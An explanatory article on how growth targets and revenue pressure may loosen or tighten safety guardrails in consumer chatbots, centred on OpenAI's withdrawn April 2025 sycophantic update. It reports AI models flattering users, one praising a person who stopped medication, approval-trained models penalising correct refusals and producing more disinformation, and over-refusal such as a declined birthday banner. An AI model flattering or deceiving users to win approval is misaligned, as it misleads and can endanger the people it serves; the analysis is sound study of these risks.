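# Commercial pressure and safety guardrails in consumer AI products

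## What guardrails in a consumer chatbot are, and who sets them

Consumer AI products are chatbots, AI companions and image generators that people use directly, on a website or a phone. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI; its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A guardrail is any measure that limits what such a product will say or do, whether the company trains it into the underlying AI model or adds it around the model. Guardrails enforce a design boundary, the line a company draws between what its product should and should not do. Companies also set themselves targets for users and revenue, and critics often say these targets lead companies to move their design boundaries.

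Where guardrails are set matters partly because people bring personal troubles to these products. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites Pew surveys in which around half of American adults used chatbots and 14% used them for companionship or emotional support. The commission saw no meaningful policy distinction between products sold as companions and general chatbots that people use as companions.

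### One message, five layers

When a user tells a chatbot that they have been thinking about hurting themselves, five layers can change its reply.

The trained model writes the reply, and its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Companies adjust the weights partly through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them using reward signals, and it then updates the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and how much each signal counts affects how the model behaves. To train Claude for conversations about self-harm, Anthropic combines human feedback with data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character, and in-house experts advise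 on what Claude should and shouldn't do.

Retraining can change this layer substantially. Anthropic tested its models on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, with no other instructions in place. By its own grading, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios, and Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, did so in 86%. On single messages with clear risk, the two models scored 97.2% and 98.6%, so testing only single messages would have missed most of the difference.

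Training is usually based on a written document, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or outside developer can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule forbids helping someone build a bomb. The model also avoids abusive language by default, but a user can override this by asking to be insulted for fun, and the model should generally comply. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests whether they do, so editing the Spec does not by itself change any reply.

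The system prompt, by contrast, is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and changes to it take effect without any training. Claude's includes guidance on sensitive conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 acknowledges that some of the model's responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse. Anthropic largely fixed the problem by rewriting the system prompt on its own website and left the retraining to future releases. But Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that these updates do not reach the API, which other businesses use to build on the model. A business with its own app on Fable 5 would therefore have to write its own instructions.

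Classifiers are separate programs that run alongside the model and label messages. Claude's website uses one to look for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, the site shows a banner with helplines and other human support. Classifiers can also affect the reply. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a detection can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response. In Fable 5, the cybersecurity and biology classifiers pass the requests they flag to an older model. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, has the same weights without those safeguards.

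Account settings are the last kind of guardrail, and age is the setting that matters most here. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses and the times of day they log on. A new estimate can move an account from the adult version to the teen version, which has no advertising and restricts content such as romantic roleplay and graphic violence. Adults can move back by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults resented having to do this. Anthropic instead bars everyone under 18 from Claude's consumer service.

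### What can change overnight, and under the same name

| Layer | Needs retraining? | How fast it has changed | Can it change while the model's name stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes, unless the company restores an older version | Five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year; around 24 hours to restore an older version | Yes in ChatGPT; no for a Claude model ID |
| Written rules | Not for the text, but usually for the behaviour | The Model Spec usually aims up to three months ahead of the models | Yes |
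| System prompt | No | Overnight | Yes |
| Classifiers | Not of the main model | Within two days of Fable 5's release | Yes |
| Account settings | No | Whenever the age estimate changes | Yes |

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users. The company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took 24 hours. All five major updates in that period were called GPT-4o, so a person who had used GPT-4o for a year had used several different models.

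Developers who pay for direct access to Claude get a firmer promise. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a given model ID never change. The guarantee does not cover the software around the weights, including the safety classifiers and the sampling step, which uses the model's probabilities to pick each next piece of text. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

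In consumer products, the system prompt is the layer that outsiders can follow most easily, at least in part. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, tracks the versions that Anthropic publishes. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a new prompt in January 2026, three months after its release, and Opus 4 got two, all without a new version number. According to a summary Willison had an AI model write, the prompt lost its explicit rules against encouraging dependence, such as one against inviting the user to keep talking, when Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5. This may have loosened a guardrail, or Anthropic may have trained the same behaviour into the new model or moved the rules into unpublished parts of the prompt. Outsiders can't tell which from the published text. Researchers call any change in a product's behaviour "drift", whether or not the company announces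 it.

### Product teams and the decision to launch

Product teams in consumer technology usually plan by the quarter and judge their work by a few numbers. One is daily active users, the number of different people who use the product on a given day; OpenAI publicises a weekly version. Another is retention, the share of users who return after a set interval, such as a week or a month.

To find out whether a change improves these numbers, a team runs an A/B test. Some users get the new version, and the team compares their behaviour with everyone else's. If 61% of the test group returned the following week, against 60% of the rest, a team with a growth goal would have good reason to ship the change. Even this small difference would amount to 12 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. But the team can't tell from the test why people came back, because a chatbot that solved someone's problem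 and one that flattered them could produce the same result.

As of 2025, OpenAI ran the A/B test at the end of a longer review. Staff first ran a candidate model through automated tests of skills and personality. Experienced model designers then spent time talking to it, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests followed, and failing some of them was supposed to stop the release. A published safety framework added further requirements for the most capable models. Finally, a small number of users tried the model, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns.

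Who gives final approval is less clear. OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch the April 2025 update after weighing good test results against the unease of some expert testers, but it does not name the officer or committee that made the final decision. The process for changing the Model Spec is somewhat better documented. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Product, safety, legal and communications staff all give input, so commercial and safety concerns are considered in the same process. There is no public record of which concern prevailed on a given rule.

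### The commercial setting at the end of 2026

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay for a subscription, according to *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, citing Bloomberg. Eleven in twelve users bring in no subscription money, which partly explains the company's interest in advertising. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing fast. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target, and that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

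Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion, in what *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes as the biggest initial public offering ever. OpenAI filed confidential draft papers for its own listing in June and now plans to go public in 2027. When it filed, it said some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026).

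On 3 December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's most important metric would no longer be weekly users, though it still plans to increase them. The new metric is "time-discounted revenue", which is expected future revenue converted to its value today. Brockman wrote that staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and that most projects should aim at a horizon of about six months. He also wrote that OpenAI should welcome pressures that make it a more disciplined business and resist those that get in the way of its mission, according to 凤凰网科技.

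Listed companies in the United States have long reported their results every quarter, so news of a shortfall comes out on a fixed schedule. A private company can sometimes keep a missed target quiet, but The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's shortfall on the day of Brockman's memo, and AI stocks fell. If a stricter guardrail drives away subscribers, the loss shows up in revenue within months, while a harm that the guardrail prevented never appears in the accounts. Harms that do happen can lead to lawsuits that affect the accounts, but often much later. It is hard to know in advance how strongly this difference affects decisions about guardrails, and OpenAI has yet to report a quarter as a public company.

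### Features, rules and teams

A safety function is something a company says protects its users. It can be a product feature, a written rule, or a team with a stated power, and which of these it is affects how someone can check whether the protection is still there.

The helpline banner on Claude's website is a feature. An outsider can type a test message and see whether the banner appears. A company could still weaken the banner without removing it by making the classifier that triggers it slower to react.

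In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Anyone can read this rule and compare it with earlier editions, but it is harder to check whether OpenAI follows it, because the rule concerns the company's intentions in training. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended.

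Anthropic's Safeguards team is an example of the third kind. It writes the policy on permitted uses, tests models before release, and can warn users or close their accounts. Anthropic's description of the team does not mention a power to stop a release, which would matter most if safety conflicted with a launch date. Teams are also the hardest safety function to observe from outside, since a team can keep its name while its staff and influence change. OpenAI lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics during a wider change of leadership before its planned listing, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. One Axios source saw the wider departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The exits alone don't show that the safety teams lost any authority.

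### Limits can be wrong in both directions

A guardrail can fail by letting through an answer that hurts someone, or by blocking a request that is harmless or deserves an answer, which is known as over-refusal. A classifier typically scores each message and reacts when the score passes a threshold. If the company lowers the threshold, the classifier will catch more people in danger but also flag more novelists and suicide-prevention researchers. Raising it has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors at once takes a better classifier or model, so it is hard to judge a guardrail from figures for only one of them. For self-harm, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 handled 98.6% of clearly risky messages appropriately and refused 0.075% of harmless ones.

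Anthropic has had more trouble with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. In one test, models had to continue older conversations in which an earlier Claude model may already have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back harder, found that the pushback could feel excessive to users, and toned it down in Opus 4.5. The change was probably part sensible correction and part concession to what users enjoy. A loosened limit is therefore weak evidence of commercial pressure without knowing how strict the limit was before.

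Commercial interests can also tighten a limit. In an example in Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it. Claude is to recognise the video-game character Sonic, decline, and offer a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the request and got the axolotl. The parent would see this as over-refusal, since a home-made banner harms nobody, but it protects Anthropic against copyright claims. Next to the rule about characters is a new ban on reproducing song lyrics, which appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

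## The argument that growth targets move safety limits

Critics of AI companies often describe growth teams and safety teams as rivals, with the growth teams usually winning. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), OpenAI's safety teams do important work but are "structurally outgunned by growth teams whose success is measured in engagement metrics". The argument behind this complaint doesn't require anyone at the company to be careless or cynical. It has four steps:

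1. Companies measure growth every week, while harm is rare, arrives late and is hard to trace to the product.
2. Managers judge staff on what the company measures, so staff put more of their effort into growth.
3. Each small loosening of a guardrail helps the growth figures a little and appears to do no harm.
4. The loosened guardrail becomes the baseline for the next decision, so small changes can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved in one go.

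Other industries provide decent evidence that financial targets draw attention away from safety, but the evidence that small relaxations of safety limits build on each other is more mixed.

### What an A/B test can miss

Suppose a company gives 100,000 users a looser version of its chatbot, keeps another 100,000 on the old version, and gets the same result as in the earlier example, 61% against 60%. Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap between groups this large, so the company can be confident that the looser version helps growth.

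Suppose the looser version also doubles the rate of serious harm, from one user in 100,000 each week to two. On average, the company would see two cases in the group using the looser version and one in the other. But about 40% of the time, the looser version would show no more cases than the old one. If the company then released it to all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, 12,000 more people would come to serious harm every week. These numbers are invented, but a test of this size could miss an increase in any sufficiently rare harm.

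The example also assumes that the company can count the cases. Someone who comes to harm may stop writing to the chatbot, and the chatbot may have been one influence among many. JCOTS found little scientific evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though it found growing evidence that such harm correlates with chatbot use. It also noted that commercial chatbots have no independent safety testing or incident reporting that could settle the matter.

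Outsiders can't easily fill this gap. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, writes that researchers can study a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows people, at least on public profiles, but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Even under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, he writes, companies mostly run their own tests and set their own definitions of harmful behaviour.

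A company can still measure some risks before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide showed a gap of 30 percentage points between two of its models. Harm is hard to measure partly because measuring it takes work, and a team under pressure to grow has less time for that work.

### A model of two competing tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

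In a simple version of the model for an AI company, an employee puts effort *g* into growth and effort *s* into safety. Each unit of growth effort earns a reward *a*, and each unit of safety effort earns a reward *b*. The rewards could be bonuses, promotions or praise. The effort also costs the employee something:

cost = ½(g² + s²) + kgs

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The number *k*, here between 0 and 1, sets how strongly work on one task raises the cost of the other, for instance because both compete for the same hours. The employee chooses *g* and *s* to maximize total reward minus cost.

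An extra unit of growth effort earns *a* and costs g + ks, so the employee keeps adding growth effort until the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to safety effort, which gives two equations:

a = g + ks

b = s + kg

From the first, g = a − ks. Putting this into the second gives b = s + ka − k²s, and therefore:

s = (b − ka) / (1 − k²)

A higher reward for growth therefore reduces safety effort whenever *k* is above zero. If the reward for safety, *b*, is 0.5, *k* is 0.4 and the reward for growth is 1.0, safety effort is 0.1/0.84, or about 0.12. If the company raises the reward for growth to 1.2, safety effort falls to 0.02/0.84, or about 0.02, while growth effort rises from 0.95 to 1.19. The employee does four fifths less safety work, even though the reward for it is still 0.5. To restore the lost effort, the company would have to raise that reward to 0.58.

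The numbers are only illustrative. Safety effort falls this steeply because the reward for safety was already weak. If *b* were 1.0, the same change would cut safety effort from 0.71 to 0.62, a much smaller proportional drop. The sign of *k* matters even more. If reading users' complaints helped an employee with both growth and safety, *k* could be negative, and a higher reward for growth would then increase safety effort.

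The simple version also assumes that the employer can see and reward both kinds of effort, and that employees care about safety only as far as *b* reflects it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model allows for inaccurate measurements and for workers who dislike risk. They think the full model best suits pay over short periods, such as a month or a quarter. Product teams usually plan over similar periods.

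If the employer can't measure safety at all, it can't pay for safety directly and can only weaken the reward for growth. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus for the measured task. This result assumes that people will willingly do some work without extra pay. They also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A separate safety team divides the work this way, but growth staff then have even less reason to think about safety, so a lot depends on whether the safety team can stop a launch.

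Using the model to support the whole argument has two problems. First, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume an employer who anticipates how workers will respond. A company that valued safety and understood the model would set modest rewards for growth, so a company that sets large ones has either overlooked the effect or accepted it. Second, safety effort in the model does not depend on past rewards. If the company lowers the reward for growth back to 1.0, safety effort returns to 0.12 at once, so the claim that loosened limits become the new baseline needs separate evidence.

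### Earnings forecasts and workplace injuries

Listed companies face a target every quarter, when investors compare their earnings with analysts' forecasts. Missing the target can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below the analysts' forecast.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether workers get hurt more often when companies are straining to meet these forecasts. They combined US injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the finances of the company that owned each workplace. The data included 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They left out financial firms, where physical injuries are rare, and regulated firms, which already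 have outside oversight.

Caskey and Ozel couldn't observe pressure directly, so they looked for firms that had met the earnings forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents. Earlier research had found that these firms were more likely to have massaged their earnings. Their median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees, against 3.69 for firms that had missed the forecast or beaten it comfortably. After controlling for other factors, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 5% to 15% higher at the firms under the most pressure. In their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they put the difference at roughly 12%.

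At the firms under pressure, injuries rose with output per employee, which suggests people were working faster or longer. Injuries also rose when these firms cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. This second link is less certain because companies don't publish a separate figure for safety spending.

Pressure to reach earnings forecasts probably explains the injuries better than busy quarters do. A busy quarter could both lift a firm's earnings and wear out its workers, but firms that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had busy quarters too, and they had fewer injuries. The effect is moderate, and the study can't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries.

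It is harder to say how large the effect would be at an AI company. Employers in the study had to report injuries to the government, while nobody outside an AI company keeps a comparable count of harm from chatbots, which could make safety easier to neglect. But software engineers can often reverse a bad change in a day.

Going public could also affect safety. UCLA Anderson Review describes later research in which safety records improved in the two years after private-equity firms took listed companies private. The new owners no longer faced quarterly forecasts, but they also had a reason to present a clean record when they sold. OpenAI, which plans to go public in 2027, has a similar reason for caution now and will face quarterly forecasts once it is public.

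### How NASA got used to warning signs

The best-known account of a loosened standard becoming normal is about NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped past rubber seals called O-rings, and Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam struck it. NASA had known about both problems for years. Vaughan's *System Effects* traces how engineers and managers came to accept them, drawing partly on her work for the board that investigated the Columbia accident.

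Every shuttle flight had some technical anomalies, so damaged seals or loose foam did not stand out. A flight with little or no damage might follow one with damage, and engineers would conclude they had fixed the problem. When the damage kept recurring, they began to treat it as expected. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle could fly with such damage. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

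NASA also needed to meet its launch dates, partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to fully study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to survive. If the same pattern held at an AI company, the company would still fix obvious failures quickly but would loosen its safety limits where the evidence of harm was unclear.

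Most of the people involved believed they were acting properly. They followed NASA's rules, and its launch reviews were open and adversarial. But the reviewers relied on the project teams for information, and NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over all its safety work. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and local safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

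Vaughan's evidence is detailed, but it covers one agency and two disasters. Many organisations probably tolerate small anomalies for years without an accident, and nobody writes a history of them. In an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. People rated the manager who narrowly escaped failure about as highly as the successful one. In further studies, people who knew about a near-miss chose riskier options because the danger felt smaller.

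BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA by the business professor Peter Madsen and colleagues, which found that staff recognised more near-misses when leaders stressed safety over other goals, such as efficiency. This is some of the more direct evidence for a link between a company's targets and its gradual acceptance of risk.

Research on deliberate wrongdoing is less consistent. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which 73 students solved maths problems and paid themselves for correct answers. Students whose pay per answer rose in stages, from $0.25 to $2.50, cheated at twice the rate of the others. But in the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit serious corruption when they got the chance immediately than when they had worked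 up to it through minor acts. Neither result applies easily to guardrails, because the participants knew they were breaking a rule. Staff who loosen a guardrail may believe they are acting safely, as NASA's engineers did, so the near-miss studies are more relevant.

Some people who work on AI security already see the pattern in their field. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison recommends an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies. Willison himself worries about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. He doubts that anyone will take it seriously until an attack causes serious, well-publicised economic harm.

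### Why companies might tighten limits anyway

Safety can be good for business. MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) gives the example of the aluminium company Alcoa, whose chief executive, Paul O'Neill, set a goal of zero injuries at all 342 of its facilities. To prevent injuries, managers had to understand and control the manufacturing process, which also lowered costs and improved quality. Six years later, Alcoa's revenues had tripled. This is a single case, though, and the growth may have had other causes. A factory manager also sees injuries directly, whereas someone choosing between two chatbots has little way of knowing which is safer.

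Tsoy (2026) gives a more formal version of the idea in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In his model, one company provides an AI model and several competing businesses use it in their products. Accidents, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, cost these businesses money through fines or damage to their reputation. A business that makes its product safer lowers its costs and can take sales from its competitors. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, it will generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

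The company that provides the model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it benefits through the fees it negotiates and so receives only part of the value. It may therefore invest too little. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and also run their own apps. In their own apps, they bear the damage to their reputation directly, which should push them towards more safety.

However, Tsoy assumes that more investment in safety never makes the AI model less useful. This leaves out cases where users enjoy something that is bad for them, such as flattery, which is where growth targets would be most likely to loosen a guardrail. His analysis also excludes catastrophic risks, and in it companies have a reason to invest in safety only when accidents cost them money. If a harm stays hidden or falls only on the user, a company gains little by preventing it.

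Lawsuits and regulation can make a company pay for more of the harm. Caskey and Ozel's study suggests this works to some extent. Among the firms under pressure, injury rates were 4.8% lower at workplaces in states with high premiums for workers' injury insurance. They were more than 6% lower where unions were strong, and firms that depended more on government contracts also had fewer injuries. In Tsoy's model, a legal safety minimum raises investment, but a strict one also cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

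Liability works best when the victim can prove who caused the harm. Music publishers can show a court the lyrics a chatbot reproduced, but a family that believes months of conversation worsened a relative's illness has a much harder case to prove. If liability is the main influence on guardrails, they are likely to be tightest around harms that are easy to prove, which may not be the most serious.

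### Innocent reasons for loosening

A company may loosen a guardrail to correct over-refusal, which would be reasonable even if it had no interest in growth. But refusals also annoy customers, so a company chasing growth would want fewer of them too, and a drop in refusals is consistent with either motive. Whether harmful answers rise at the same time is more informative. They usually do when a company simply raises a classifier's threshold. Even then, the company might honestly judge that a few more harmful answers are acceptable in exchange for many fewer wrongful refusals.

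Companies can also loosen guardrails by accident. Training an AI model is difficult, and a change meant to improve one behaviour can damage another. In those cases, a company's motives may explain little about why the guardrail loosened.

But commercial goals can affect which mistakes happen. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote competing versions, another AI model playing an audience of 20 people chose between them, and the researchers trained the models on the winning versions. They then used a separate AI model to look for problems such as false product claims and disinformation.

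The trained models produced harmful content more often than the untrained models in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model. For the other, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although the simulated audience still preferred the trained model's posts. So training for approval often, but not always, increased dishonesty in these tests. The experiment used small models and a mostly artificial audience, and it measured deceptive writing, so it provides little evidence about guardrails on subjects like self-harm.

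Nobody in the experiment asked for more disinformation. If a company trained a chatbot on users' approval and got a similar result, its staff could truthfully call it a mistake, even though the wish to please users had caused it. This makes the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 hard to classify. The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI was correcting an error, but some expert testers had felt uneasy before the launch.

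### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be true of the same company. For example, a company might loosen a guardrail to meet growth targets, then tighten it after a lawsuit. But the explanations lead to different expectations about when limits change and what happens next.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth targets move limits | Limits loosen after a target rises or growth slows, mainly where strictness costs users. Good growth figures outweigh staff warnings. | A company keeps a strict limit that costs it many users, with no lawsuit, law or public outcry behind it. |
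| Safety sells | Companies tighten limits before anyone forces them to, and customers prefer the safer product. | Users return more often to a less safe version, and the company keeps it for that reason. |
| Liability makes harm expensive | Limits tighten after lawsuits and new laws, mostly for harms that are easy to prove. | A company loosens a limit while facing a serious lawsuit over the same kind of harm. |
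| Loosening corrects over-refusal | Wrongful refusals fall and harmful answers rise little or not at all. The company can show which earlier refusals were wrong. | Harmful answers rise substantially, and the company keeps the change. |
| Mistakes need no motive | Errors make products too strict about as often as too loose. The company reverses them even when users liked the result. | Errors mostly favour growth, or managers knew about the problem and launched anyway. |

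Timing alone is weak evidence for any of these explanations. Product teams make changes all the time, so some loosening would probably have followed the growth goal OpenAI set in October 2025 whether or not the goal caused it. Internal messages in which staff weigh a guardrail against a growth figure would be much stronger evidence, as would results from the same safety test before and after a change.

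## Training on user approval: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 probably made ChatGPT more flattering because OpenAI had trained it on what users liked. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and employees gave The New York Times another. The accounts agree on most events but differ on how clearly staff had identified the flattery before launch.

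### How a flattering answer can win

A company that trains a model on several reward signals has to combine them. The simplest way is to give each signal a weight and add up the weighted scores. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the model writes two possible replies. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and 0.4 on a signal based on thumbs-up data. The flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

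frank = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The totals are equal when 0.3 = 0.8w, or w = 0.375. If thumbs-up data has more than 37.5% of the weight, the flattering reply gets the higher total, and training makes similar replies more likely.

The weight at which flattery wins differs from one conversation to another. If the user wanted praise for stopping a medicine, the flattering reply might score only 0.1 on the main signal, and it would win only if the weight were above 58%. As a company raises the weight, flattery should therefore spread first to conversations where it lowers the main signal's score only slightly.

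Several changes that look harmless alone can also do harm together. Suppose three changes each move 15 percentage points of weight to the thumbs-up signal. With any one of them, the frank reply still scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.56. With all three, it scores lower, at 0.62 to 0.68. OpenAI described a similar problem with the April update, which combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", but it did not publish the weights.

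Meta did publish the weights it gave each training signal in a similar experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes three versions of the model behind the company's chatbot, all trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The versions differed in the weight given to a third signal, a prediction of whether the user would react with a heart emoji, which was set at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each signal had its own prompts, so the weights set the balance between three kinds of training rather than combining three scores for the same reply.

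In a live A/B test, heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one, from about one per thousand messages. The models' helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and their safety scores also fell. The heart signal sometimes penalised refusals, even correct ones, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety signal to counteract this.

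The version with the highest weight also started saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, because people often give a heart at the end of a chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Whether training on approval makes a chatbot prolong conversations therefore depends on which behaviour users reward.

### From HH to GG

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the weeks before the launch, drawing on employees' accounts. Engineers built many candidates for the April update, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried these on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees said a version known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly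 had become an important measure for the product team.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off, according to one of its members. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI gave performance metrics more weight than such impressions when it made its decision.

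OpenAI describes a weaker warning in its own account. It wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, though some testers worried more about the change in tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. But ignoring a problem that a specialist team has already named looks more like a choice than overlooking a vague unease, which managers can easily underrate.

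OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Complaints began almost at once. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying examples. In one, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

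By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. On Tuesday, Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Fortune. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its post described GG as more balanced, which was presumably true compared with HH. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form.

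OpenAI staff gave several explanations for HH's behaviour. According to the Times, the teams that investigated it concluded that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, instead pointed to unintended effects of the system prompt at launch. Georgetown Law quotes both remarks. In its post, OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs data is the leading suspected cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the flattery it caused.

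OpenAI had trained on user preferences before it used the thumbs data. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes Altman's push to improve ChatGPT later that year. In passages quoted on ziyunli's personal website, people involved in training said that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day. OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model very much. Engineers kept relying on these signals for later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them. This makes the April update look less like an isolated mistake.

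### Why the reviews missed it

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results because none of those required before a release measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. A sycophancy test would have been feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy.

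OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A model that told a well-meaning person their bad idea was brilliant could pass most of them. The company was developing tests for hallucination, where a model makes things up, and for deception, but had mainly used them to track progress, not to block launches.

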